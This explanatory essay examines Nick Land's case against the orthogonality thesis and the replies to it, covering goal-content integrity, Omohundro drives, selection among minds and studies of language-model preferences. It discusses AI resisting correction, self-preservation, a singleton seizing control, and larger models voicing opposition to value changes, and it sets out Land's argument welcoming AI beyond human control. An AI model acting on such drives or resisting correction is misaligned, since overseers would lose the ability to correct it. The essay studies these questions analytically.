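# Nick Land's Case against the Orthogonality Thesis, and the Replies to It

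## What do Bostrom and Yudkowsky claim, and why did Land object?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a mind with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. If the thesis is true, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still care only about paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based much of his case for the danger of advanced AI on it.

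The English philosopher Nick Land rejected the thesis in blog posts in 2013 and 2014. He thought that intelligence tends to increase itself, and that trying to fix human values in a superintelligence (a mind far beyond the human level) is misguided. Both sides think that machines could far surpass humans, and neither expects such machines to be kind by default, but Yudkowsky wants to prevent that outcome, while Land welcomed it.

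### What the thesis covers

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, each point would stand for an agent that could logically exist. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* repeats the definition almost word for word.

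Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Some philosophers use "rational" in a richer sense, in which certain goals are irrational however cleverly a person pursues them. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a pinprick on a Wednesday. That may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and planning would give a machine its power over the world. So Bostrom's thesis is compatible with the claim that a truly wise being would never bother with paperclips.

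People on both sides of the argument tend to confuse three claims. The first, Bostrom's own, is only that clever minds with strange goals are possible. The second, which follows from the first, is that intelligence by itself does not guarantee friendliness. The third, strong orthogonality, is that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal adds no special difficulty to building one at all.

Bostrom does not assert strong orthogonality in the 2012 paper. In a footnote he warns that the thesis does not make it "practically easy" to give a superintelligence some chosen goal, even for people who know how to build the intelligent part. He also thinks that some goals are easier to build in than others, and that a machine devoted to calculating the decimals of pi would probably be simpler to make than one with human values. That guess looks less certain now that language models learn from enormous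 amounts of human writing, but the thesis does not depend on it, because the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

As Bostrom defines it, the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. It would hold even if every superintelligence ever built ended up with the same goal, so long as one with a different goal could have existed. Evidence about what intelligent systems tend to want therefore bears much more on forecasts, and perhaps on strong orthogonality, than on Bostrom's thesis.

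### The case for it

The oldest support for the thesis comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On his view, a machine could know every moral truth and still not be motivated to act on any of them. This conflicts with a natural objection to the thesis, which is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is good and that the discovery would motivate it.

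Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate by themselves, which may be wrong. Even if some beliefs can, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even be built so differently from humans that it has nothing corresponding to belief or desire as humans know them. An opponent has to rule out all of these possibilities, which is much harder than showing that moral knowledge sometimes motivates people.

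Bostrom also warns against trusting intuition, using Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky suggests that the artist treated attractiveness as a property of the woman and never asked what a giant insect would find attractive. Someone who expects a superintelligence to find paperclips pointless may be making the same mistake about pointlessness. This explains why the thesis feels wrong to many people at first, but it doesn't show that the thesis is true.

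In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong offers something closer to a proof, for a somewhat narrower version of the thesis. He starts by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent with unlimited computing power, which considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Its reward can be changed without altering the rest of its definition. No physical machine could run AIXI, so Armstrong argues separately that agents with arbitrary goals are physically possible too. He then argues that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with any goal, and he extends the result to any superintelligence that humans could build directly or indirectly. He points out that anyone who denies all this must hold that,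 for some goal, a whole society with a million years and vast resources would inevitably fail to build an efficient machine that pursues it.

In *General purpose intelligence*, a draft he posted online, Armstrong argues against people who assume that if "the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality". He would count the paper a success if it forced them to produce positive arguments. Land only partly fits this description. He expected advanced minds to converge, but on something that gave human welfare no special place, and he offered arguments for his view.

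Yudkowsky states the thesis most fully in a later article for the reference site Arbital. He asks the reader to imagine aliens who credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip that humanity makes. People would easily see how to proceed. They would estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield, search for plans with high yields, and carry out the best one. A machine that goes through the same steps without wanting money is a paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky draws a strong form of orthogonality from this, which holds that an intelligent agent faces no difficulty in pursuing a goal beyond the difficulty of the goal itself.

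The example makes it very plausible that planning machinery can serve any goal. It is weaker evidence about how engineers actually produce intelligence, since a particular training method might favour some goals over others. Yudkowsky accepts that particular designs may not be orthogonal, and presents orthogonality as a fact about the whole space of possible designs.

### Why a goal might stay put

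These arguments concern whether a mind with a strange goal could exist. A sceptic can accept that it could and still expect it to lose that goal as it becomes more intelligent. The standard answer is that an agent judges any proposed change to its goals by its current goals.

Let U be the measure by which an agent ranks outcomes today, and let W be another measure that it could adopt instead. To decide, the agent asks how much U each choice would bring about. If its future self will be equally capable either way, a future self that aims at U should secure at least as much U as one that aims at W:

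E[U | aim at U] ≥ E[U | aim at W]

So the agent keeps U, however good the world would look by the standard of W. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. He considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival, because the survival of any one copy may not matter much to a program that can copy itself.

Bostrom lists several exceptions to the argument. An agent may adopt a new goal so that others who can see its goals will trust it. It may already want to become a different kind of agent, such as a more compassionate one. It may drop part of its goal if storing that part takes more resources than it will ever be worth. Humans change their goals quite willingly, as when people decide to have a child whom they do not yet value but expect to love for its own sake.

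The inequality assumes equal capability, and it could reverse if a change of goals came with a large gain in ability. Land's version of a thought experiment about Gandhi and a pill depends on this combination.

### Omohundro drives and the value-loading project

Most of an agent's goals are instrumental, meaning that the agent pursues them for the sake of something else. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would share many instrumental goals, whatever their final goals were. These shared goals, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources, are now usually called Omohundro drives. Omohundro defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He remarks that people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say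 they have a drive to do it.

The drives would arise in a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi, because it will get further if it continues to exist, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has more hardware and better algorithms. Even a limited goal can give an agent a use for more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to recount them repeatedly, since each check makes success very slightly more certain and it has no other goal.

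Bostrom also lists greater intelligence, with more qualifications than the other items. Intelligence uses time, energy and storage, so an agent should want only as much as is worthwhile for its final goal. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He makes an exception for an agent with open-ended goals that has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence and shaping the future as it likes. That agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly, though still as a means. Land's objection to the thesis starts with his denial that the drives are merely means.

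Together, these ideas imply that the makers of an AI need to give it the right final goals before it becomes powerful, a task called value-loading. Yudkowsky's circle spoke of building "Friendly AI". Intelligence will not supply good goals by itself, and the drives make almost any goal dangerous in a powerful enough agent, since people and their planet are resources and people may also get in the way. Once such an agent is running, it has reason to resist correction.

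Yudkowsky set out the same reasoning shortly before Land's attack, in a blog post of 5 May 2013 titled "Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications", which Pablo's wiki entry *Orthogonality thesis* lists. Orthogonality is one of the five theses. Two of the others are that human values are complex and that they are fragile, so that leaving out one component could ruin the result. Yudkowsky can therefore hold strong orthogonality and still think value-loading is extremely hard. An agent that has human values may pursue them as easily as it would pursue paperclips, but somebody first has to get those values into the agent intact.

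He has since become more pessimistic about that. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the institute, argue that engineers grow modern AI systems through training and do not design their goals. Training rewards behaviour, and the goals it produces may differ from anything the trainers intended. They call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The book still makes the possibility claim, but puts more emphasis on how little control anyone has over which goals a system ends up with. Bostrom appears never to have withdrawn or revised the thesis.

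### Land and the people he was answering

Nick Land (born 1962) taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998. There he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed French theory with science fiction, cybernetics and the occult. In his work since that period, he has been hostile to human-centred philosophy and has treated capitalism as a process with its own momentum. He later moved to Shanghai. His publisher, Urbanomic, describes him in *Nick Land* as a "writer, journalist, and blogger".

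By then he was also a leading voice of neoreaction, an anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian movement that had formed around the blogger Curtis Yarvin. His long 2012 online essay gave it a philosophical grounding and another name, the Dark Enlightenment. As Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* summarises it, Land saw modern politics as a constant transfer of resources from the productive to the unproductive, and he looked forward to the collapse of the postwar order and the rule of a force he called "technocapital" or simply "Intelligence". He has also written in favour of ideas that critics class as scientific racism. These views help explain why he did not see the prospect of AI escaping human control as a disaster, though they don't settle whether he was right about orthogonality.

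Land published "Against Orthogonality" and "Monkey Business" in 2013 and "Will-to-Think" in 2014 on his blog Outside In, at xenosystems.net. The site went offline in 2022, and a selection of its posts came out as the book *Xenosystems* in 2024.

Land's immediate opponents were fellow neoreactionaries. "Against Orthogonality" grew out of a long Twitter argument with Michael Anissimov, who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he took up neoreaction. "Will-to-Think" replies to the pseudonymous blogger Nyan, who had asked Land to consider separately whether an unrestrained intelligence explosion was possible, feasible and desirable. Nyan thought that people should steer the future towards human flourishing, and he could not see why Land objected to this.

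This setting affected what "orthogonality" meant in the dispute. Malcolm Pollack (2017), in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, explains the quarrel in "Monkey Business" as being about ends and means in general. The orthogonalists there believed that human purposes stand above the means that serve them. In their view, for example, capitalism exists for human welfare and has gone wrong once accumulation becomes its own end. Land denied that such higher purposes exist. In "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack quotes at length, he defines the view he opposes as the claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence".

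Bostrom, by contrast, uses "final goal" to mean whatever an agent's decisions in fact aim at. Such a goal need not be transcendent, noble or even sensible, so making paperclips can be one. Pollack accepts Land's framing and concludes that an orthogonalist who wants more than freely chosen goals must appeal to God. That may be a fair challenge to a traditionalist like Anissimov, but it does not apply to Bostrom's 2012 paper, which argues that goals can vary freely.

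Land's objection still applied to Yudkowsky's programme. If Land was right that a mind's intelligence shifts its goals towards becoming more intelligent, value-loading would fail even with flawless engineering. He also argued that a mind ought to put thinking above whatever it currently values, and if so, the programme would not deserve to succeed.

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky is known to have replied to Land by name. A later editor of the posts wrote that, according to unnamed sources, Bostrom was satisfied with how Land retold one of Bostrom's scenarios in another post, "Pythia Unbound", but approval of a paraphrase would have no bearing on the argument. Anissimov and Nyan replied directly to Land at the time. From 2024, so did Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, and the readers who argued with her about Land's book.

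## Does intelligence have a goal of its own?

Land believed that it does, and that the goal is more intelligence. Where Bostrom pictured intelligence and goals as independent axes, Land imagined a diagonal. As minds become more intelligent, he thought, their goals change, and they change towards becoming more intelligent still. He spread the factual case for this over several short posts and never laid it out step by step. In order, it runs roughly like this:

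1. Natural selection produced everything that humans value, and nothing human stands outside it ("Hell-Baked").
2. Selection creates final goals only by enlarging instrumental ones, so the Omohundro drives are the only real purposes ("Against Orthogonality").
3. An advanced mind has to act on itself, and in doing so it examines its own goals ("Stupid Monsters" and "More Thought").
4. A mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete a mind that serves any other goal ("Against Orthogonality").
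5. The most intelligent minds will therefore end up pursuing intelligence itself.

The conclusion is a forecast, so Bostrom's thesis could be true even if the forecast is correct. In "Stupid Monsters", Land goes further and writes that enslaving a powerful mind to paperclips "simply can't be done". This claim directly contradicts Bostrom, but it needs much stronger support than the forecast does.

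### Where final goals come from

In "Hell-Baked" Land calls his outlook Social Darwinism because he thinks that "Darwinian processes have no limits relative to us". He means that selection made everything people care about, including their intelligence, by destroying whatever worked less well. He also thinks any relief from this pressure leads to decline. His claim about the past is close to ordinary biology, but the rest is a prediction. One LessWrong reader objected that people could in principle decide to stop such a process, much as an immune system can stop an infection. A defender of Land answered that the only alternative to variation and selection was stasis.

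"Against Orthogonality" uses the history of values to argue that the Omohundro drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land's reason is that final goals have never arisen in nature "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". Hypertrophy, or overgrowth, here means that something useful becomes so important to a creature that the creature wants it for its own sake. Pollack quotes the passage in *Of Machines and Monkeys* and finds this part plausible. He thinks that if nature is all there is, then love, justice and honour are adaptations that helped genes to spread.

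But "instrumental" has two meanings here. Love and a taste for sugar were means to one particular end, the spread of genes, while Omohundro drives are means to almost any end. Even if every human value began as a means to reproduction, it wouldn't follow that every human value is a form of self-preservation, efficiency or resource acquisition. Parents who die for their children act against self-preservation because of a value that selection gave them.

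The origin of a value also doesn't settle what a mind can want now. If a creature can come to want a means for its own sake, it can keep wanting it after the original purpose is gone. People who use contraception, for example, still want sex. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis would expect this. Land's sentence is also about what nature has done so far. Engineers choose training data and rewards for their own reasons, and the history of animals doesn't show that engineers can only produce minds that want intelligence.

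### A mind that acts on itself

"Stupid Monsters" makes an argument that depends less on natural history. Land writes that any advanced intelligence "has to be a volitionally self-reflexive entity", meaning that it directs and changes its own thinking and must want to think in order to do so. In "More Thought" he writes, "Intelligence, to become anything, has to be a value for itself". Jessica Taylor, who defends parts of his view, takes him to mean that a system can't be very intelligent if some other drive keeps stopping it from thinking further. Land therefore found the idea of a brilliant mind that never questions a stupid goal laughable.

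A powerful mind has to manage its own thinking, but it can do that purely as a means to another goal. A paperclip maximiser would want more intelligence whenever that led to more paperclips. Taylor accepts that such a machine might improve itself until near the end of the universe and only then start making paperclips. In Land's terms, it would have put a limit on its will-to-think, but for most of its existence an observer couldn't distinguish it from the mind Land describes.

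A paperclip maximiser might well examine its goal and discover that it was an accident of training, but Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity would still apply. People can learn that their love for their children came from natural selection and still love them. Land needs to explain why a mind that examines its goal would also give it up.

Taylor describes one way this could happen. If one simple component of a mind scores possible futures while the other components keep getting smarter, the others might develop drives of their own and find ways around the scorer. AI safety researchers worry about a similar problem, which they call inner alignment failure. Taylor's scenario is a good reason to doubt that a crude goal would survive in a carelessly built mind, but the drives that replaced it could be just as arbitrary.

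### What evolution failed to do

Land and Yudkowsky both cite human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favoured humans who spread their genes, but humans became intelligent and now pursue many things that do nothing for their genes. Yudkowsky concludes that a process can select very hard for one goal and still produce minds that want something else, so value-loading will be difficult. Land concludes that "mind-slaving is a tough-to-impossible problem". He also cites the absence of large, independent brains until a few million years ago, which he treats as a sign that selection could not keep such brains obedient. A LessWrong commenter gave simpler explanations for this absence. Brains require a lot of resources, and their benefits may not have outweighed this drawback until our ancestors could learn from one another.

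The example supports both men's view that a creation may not adopt its maker's goal, but it gives much weaker support to Land's claim about how goals change afterwards. Humans kept their appetites for sugar, sex and status, and added music, religion and abstract mathematics. Some people love thinking for its own sake, but few of them would give up everything else for it.

The comparison between human evolution and AI training may be a poor one. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls human evolution "a very bad reference class" for predicting what AI training will do. He estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genome only once. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives in its culture, he estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times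 faster than biological evolution. Engineers don't train AI by running a fast learning process inside a much slower one. Pope is arguing against a forecast of sudden jumps in AI capability, but the same difference weakens any inference from human goals to machine goals, whether Land or Yudkowsky draws it.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Taylor rejects both strong orthogonality and Land's diagonal view. She found no exact statement of the diagonal view in his posts, so she wrote one: "Final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases". Her own view, the obliqueness thesis, is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without making all agents' goals the same.

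Taylor's main argument is about coherence. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has incoherent preferences, and a trader could keep charging it a small fee to swap one for the next. An agent with fully coherent preferences acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Intelligent agents have a reason to remove loops from their preferences. But in a complicated world, full coherence takes far more computation than a simple agent can manage, so coherent preferences appear only as intelligence grows. Taylor concludes that goals and intelligence can't be independent.

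Coherence still doesn't determine which utility function an agent has, or what it initially believes about questions that no evidence can settle. Two perfectly coherent agents could disagree forever about the value of paperclips, which is why Taylor also rejects the diagonal thesis.

This argument shows that the form of an agent's preferences depends on its intelligence. It shows less about their content, which is what the dispute over paperclips is mostly about. As an agent became more intelligent, its muddled preferences about paperclips could in principle become consistent and still be about paperclips.

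Taylor has another argument that does deal with content. Agents define their goals using concepts that they revise as they learn. "Paperclip" is a convenient idea for a creature about as intelligent as a human, but to a mind that thinks in terms of fundamental physics, a paperclip may be an odd, vaguely bounded arrangement of matter. To keep its old goal, the mind would have to translate that goal into its new concepts, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for doing so. When this issue came up on LessWrong in 2026, one reader remarked that physics students don't usually change their tastes in art after a course in quantum mechanics. Another replied that gaining or losing a belief in God can change what people want. So changing concepts can evidently alter goals, but doesn't always.

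Taylor also doubts that an agent's values are a separate part of it. Suppose one agent thinks a flood has a 20% chance of happening. Another thinks the chance is 50%, but gives outcomes with a flood 0.4 times as much weight as the first agent does, and outcomes without one 1.6 times as much. They will always make the same choices, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. An observer can't tell from their behaviour alone which differences are in belief and which are in value. Taylor argues that if greater intelligence changes an agent's beliefs, it would be surprising if everything that works like a value stayed the same. She considers this argument weaker than the one from coherence. Someone could answer that an engineer who can read the machine's code has more evidence than its behaviour.

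Taylor models a limited reasoner with logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among programs. If no proof can settle a statement, its probability may end up almost anywhere, but it still shifts along the way as the market makes its probabilities more consistent. Taylor finds no way to divide this system into a part that reasoning leaves unchanged and a part on which all such reasoners would agree.

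Taylor's rough guess at how oblique goals are is three degrees off the diagonal, though she adds that it is unclear what question she is answering. She sees no good reason to doubt that something very close to a paperclip maximiser could exist.

### Selection among minds

Competition might still eliminate a crude goal that is possible but awkward to keep. The pseudonymous blogger lumpenspace, who had discussed these ideas with Taylor, makes this case for Land in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026). Lumpenspace grants that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, but disputes the expectation that a mind which keeps improving itself will stay bound to some crude goal it picked up in training.

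According to lumpenspace, keeping a goal such as making paperclips puts a machine at a disadvantage. The machine must preserve its idea of a paperclip while its other concepts change, reject changes that would make it more adaptable, and hold off rivals that pursue general capability directly. In a long enough competition, even a small disadvantage could be decisive.

An invented example shows why the size of the handicap matters. Two lineages of machines start with equal resources. One wants only to grow, and its resources increase by 10% a period. The other spends part of its effort on preserving its goal of making paperclips, and its resources increase by 9%. After n periods, the first lineage has (1.10/1.09)^n times the resources of the second. That is about 2.5 times as much after 100 periods and about 96 times as much after 500, when the paperclip lineage has about 1% of their combined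 resources.

If devotion to paperclips slows growth by a hundredth of a percentage point per period rather than a full point, the faster lineage is only about 5% ahead after 500 periods. If it doesn't slow growth, there is no gap. A paperclip maximiser that sees growth as the best route to paperclips has every reason to grow as fast as its rival. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* does not estimate how much such devotion would slow growth. The lineages might also run out of matter and energy first, since 500 periods of 10% growth would multiply their resources by about 5 × 10^20.

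One side could also win early. After 50 periods the paperclip lineage would still have about 39% of all resources. If it then seized control and shut its rival down, later growth rates wouldn't matter. This is the singleton objection, which lumpenspace calls the other side's strongest argument. The reply is that a singleton would have to keep repairing itself, policing its descendants and preparing for threats it can't fully foresee, all of which reward intelligence. In the comments, lumpenspace cites the British Empire, which was intensely inventive at its height and then stagnated and broke up.

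But a singleton that needs intelligence to protect its paperclips is still using intelligence as a means. The empire is a poor comparison because it had rivals, and its rulers died and left power to people with different aims. A machine that could copy its goals exactly might avoid this change of aims. One commenter thought becoming a singleton might not be so hard, since the largest organised powers have tended to control a growing share of Earth's resources.

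Other readers doubted that selection favours intelligence. Ants are very successful without much of it, and one reader imagined huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents defeating clever ones. Another pointed out that thinking uses energy, so competition should remove any intelligence that doesn't bring enough benefit to justify the energy it uses. In the worst case, the winners might be "locusts", space probes just clever enough to copy themselves and consume everything. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with humans for the universe, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. Taylor added that a fleet of probes with a bad strategy would lose to one with a good strategy. These are fair points, but they only support the claim that selection favours as much intelligence as the competition requires, which may be far less than Land had in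 mind.

Several readers complained that the post attacks a view nobody holds. One said that strong orthogonality is about what a designer who deeply understood intelligence could build from scratch, and that of course some goals are more likely than others to emerge from competition. That reader is right about Yudkowsky's definition. But people use paperclip maximisers in forecasts as well as in arguments about what is possible, and a forecast has to account for selection.

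To its credit, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists five results that would count against its argument:

- More capable models keep their literal training targets even when their concepts change greatly.
- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited.
- Agents with narrow goals routinely beat agents that pursue intelligence in complex environments.
- Reflection usually leaves narrow goals intact, in people or in AI.
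- A singleton locks in a crude goal before selection can act.

### Do models' preferences converge?

Experiments on language models have so far dealt with a more modest question, which is whether their preferences become more coherent, or more alike, as the models grow. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on a set of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred, and repeated the question with the order reversed. Then they fitted a utility function to the answers. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts how often the model will choose x over y:

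P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ turns the gap between the two averages, relative to the noise, into a probability. The better this formula fits, the more coherent the preferences are. The larger models gave more decisive and consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a loop, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. If a coin toss decided each pair, a quarter of triples would form a loop.

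Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a later, harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took statements from the same collection and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They then had models compare every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should choose a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one. Across 100 sets of versions and 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the comparisons kept this order across all seven versions. The models could evidently tell which versions were more attractive, since they chose the more attractive one about 97% of the time when asked to compare two versions of the same statement directly.

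Coherence also did not rise steadily with size. With reasoning turned off, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. With reasoning turned on, the figures were 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Reasoning made all three models more coherent, but it lowered the pass rate of another model, GLM-4.5-Hybrid, from 79.5% to 70.7%. The test is deliberately strict, since one small dip counts as a failure, and most of the models' choices did follow the general trend. Ajayi and colleagues also caution that companies often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

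These results bear more on Taylor's claim than on Land's. Taylor expects preferences to become more coherent as intelligence grows, and the evidence for that is mixed. Land's claim is about what minds come to want, and a model could develop perfectly coherent preferences about parrots and property rights without having any preference for intelligence.

Convergence between models would be more relevant to Land. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that Mazeika and colleagues argue that preferences converge across model families. But these models learn from much of the same human writing and go through similar training as assistants, which could make them alike even if they have no drive towards intelligence. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* also found that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the setting in which people use it, so some of these preferences may not be lasting features of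 the model.

Another result from the 2025 experiments slightly favours Bostrom. Larger models expressed more opposition to having their values changed, according to the summary in *Institutional AI* (2026). Goal-content integrity predicts this, whereas Land would expect a more intelligent mind to be more willing to give up its values. But the models were only answering questions, and none had the chance to rewrite itself.

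## Should we trust intelligence above our present values?

Even if minds put their own growth first as they become more intelligent, people could still try to prevent or restrain them. Land argued against this in "Will-to-Think", his fullest attempt to show that intelligence deserves more trust than anything people now value.

Land was answering Nyan, who wanted to treat the possibility, feasibility and desirability of an unconstrained intelligence explosion as separate questions. Separating them lets someone expect the explosion and still oppose it. Land thought the three questions were only superficially distinct. He wrote that the will-to-think is a desire, and that if nobody comes to want it, "it cannot make itself at all".

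He had a point, since people build machines because they want what the machines do. But people can want each step toward an outcome while dreading the outcome itself. Every company in a race might want a more capable AI than its rivals have, even though all of them would prefer that there were no race. An intelligence explosion could therefore be feasible, and even likely, without anyone finding it desirable.

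### Two pills for Gandhi

Defenders of the goal-preservation argument often illustrate it with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill. Gandhi refuses the pill because he opposes killing and knows he would kill people if he took it. Land found this example "more of an obstacle than an aid to thought". Gandhi knows exactly how the pill would change him, and he gains nothing by taking it.

In Land's version of the thought experiment, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent. It might also change what he wants, perhaps radically, and he can't foresee how, because only someone who has taken the pill can think the change through. Land calls wanting to take it the will-to-think. He describes the choice as "a Boolean dilemma", with only two possible answers. He reduces it to whether people trust anything more than intelligence to show them "the right thing" to do, and he answers no.

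This pill is a better test of goal preservation than the original, because the standard argument compares two future selves of equal ability. Let U₀ be how good the future will be, by Gandhi's present values, if he refuses. Suppose that his values survive the pill with probability p, in which case the future is worth U_H to him, and that otherwise it is worth U_L. He should take the pill if

p·U_H + (1 − p)·U_L > U₀

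If refusing is worth 10 to Gandhi, success 100 and failure 0 (all invented figures), he should accept the offer whenever p, the probability of success, is above 10%. If failure would make him a brilliant Gandhi working for things he now hates, and he values that at −100, p has to be above 55%.

So a Gandhi who cares only about his present values may have good reason to take the pill. Yudkowsky could agree without conceding anything, because this Gandhi is using intelligence as a means. Land's argument requires that Gandhi take the pill even when p is very low. Land might reply that nobody can estimate p when the changes are unforeseeable, but that uncertainty gives Gandhi little reason to take it.

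Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, objected that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to disturb his values. He could first work on metaethics, the study of what values are, to understand better what preserving them would mean. Or he could try to find out which ways of thinking lead to correct philosophical conclusions before applying any to himself.

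Jessica Taylor replied that the pill was never very realistic, and that years of thinking about metaethics would change Gandhi's values anyway. Dai doubted this, because some people think about metaethics, decide that there are no moral facts and keep the values they already had. He considered them overconfident, but took them as a sign that nobody yet knows where correct thinking about metaethics would lead. Even if Taylor is right, Gandhi could pause after each small step and judge the change while he still understood his old values, which Land's pill doesn't allow. Land could say that such a cautious Gandhi would lose to bolder rivals, which may be true but is no reason to trust the rivals' judgement.

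Values can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with insight. Suppose a law firm offers a young campaigner a job that would teach her a great deal. Friends who took such jobs became more capable and now find her cause naive. They may have learned something she doesn't know, or years among rich colleagues may simply have changed what they care about. Gandhi has a reason to defer to his future self if insight would produce the new values, but not if they would be a side effect of the drug. Land writes as if the new values would come from thinking, but Gandhi has no way to check whether they would.

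### Does refusal contradict itself?

Land claims that trusting anything above intelligence is "self-destructively contradictory", because anyone who ranks some value above thinking must think to defend the ranking. "We cannot, of course, agree to think about it without already deciding", he writes. Someone who won't give reasons leaves nothing to discuss, and the practical question is then who will win. Land adds that only his side can think the problem through without undermining itself.

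But a person who thinks about a choice commits only to trusting thought on that choice, and only up to a point. A student who thinks carefully about whether to work through the night, and decides to go to bed, has not committed herself to wanting as much intelligence as possible.

Land's best answer is that further thought could always overturn such a limit, so the only way to make it permanent is to stop thinking about it. This is a good argument against fixing one's values forever. But a person could accept it and still keep a limit as long as the reasons for it hold up, while continuing to check those reasons.

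Taylor offers a more careful version of Land's case. In *Book review*, written as jessicata (2024), she says she would take the pill because people's current values are too vague to apply to most of the universe. A rabbit has no preference about how to arrange the stars into computers, and human values are only somewhat better suited to such questions, so freezing them now would preserve something half-formed. She therefore thinks people should trust the values they would reach by reflection more than their current ones, and should not fear losing values by thinking.

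She limits her argument to humans and allows that a machine that already had a complete and coherent goal might think much more without changing what it does. She also says the will-to-think can coexist with other values, such as friendship, as long as those values leave room for thought. She admits that she is unusual. When she and her friends at Stanford tried to guess one another's highest value, someone guessed "computer science" for her, and she didn't object. People whose highest value is their family could agree with her about reflection and still find Land's pill too risky.

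Taylor's version is much easier to accept than Land's, and Yudkowsky accepts most of it. In 2004 he proposed that a Friendly AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Taylor and Yudkowsky differ from Land over whether reflection should start from human values.

In "Intelligence and the Good", Land argues more directly that, from the standpoint of making intelligence grow, more of it is better than less. He admits that intelligence is frightening, but says that people who notice their own stupidity can either accept it or look for a way out. He describes even a confused struggle towards greater intelligence as "immanently 'good' (self-improving)". However, something can improve itself without being good for anybody, as a con artist does when he studies his mistakes.

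Whether people should defer to a more intelligent mind depends largely on whether moral facts exist. If they do, such a mind may discover more of them, which would give people some reason to defer to it. If they don't, greater intelligence can't make a mind more accurate about them. Land puts "the right thing" in quotation marks, so it is unclear whether he thinks there is one.

Taylor thinks something like moral realism is probably true, but she expects that the morality superintelligences converged on would give little weight to humans. One reader of her review, who rejected moral realism, predicted that a superintelligence would drop human morality without finding a better one. Humans might fare badly either way, but only Taylor's view gives them a moral reason to accept that outcome.

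### Your reflection and somebody else's

Land's pill would change Gandhi, whereas Pythia would be a different mind from the start. People have reason to trust their own reflection partly because it begins with what they care about, but Pythia's would begin with different values. Taylor argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that even ideal reasoning leaves some of an agent's values and beliefs undetermined, so Pythia could reflect for ever without reaching the conclusions people would. Someone can therefore agree with Land about the pill and still see no reason to build Pythia.

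Land's defenders tend to answer with examples from the past. One remarked that people today are lucky that early humans didn't hold back from becoming more intelligent, even though those early humans would not have understood or shared modern values. In another discussion, a defender asked a LessWrong writer whether his 1999 self should have been allowed to fix the values of his present self. The writer said that letting either self fix the other's values would mostly be wise, provided both were humble about it.

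Gratitude for one's origins is weak evidence, because successors usually approve of the values they end up with. A paperclip maximiser would be glad that nobody had stopped its makers. Humans also inherited much from their ancestors, including affection for their children and friends, and a machine might inherit none of it.

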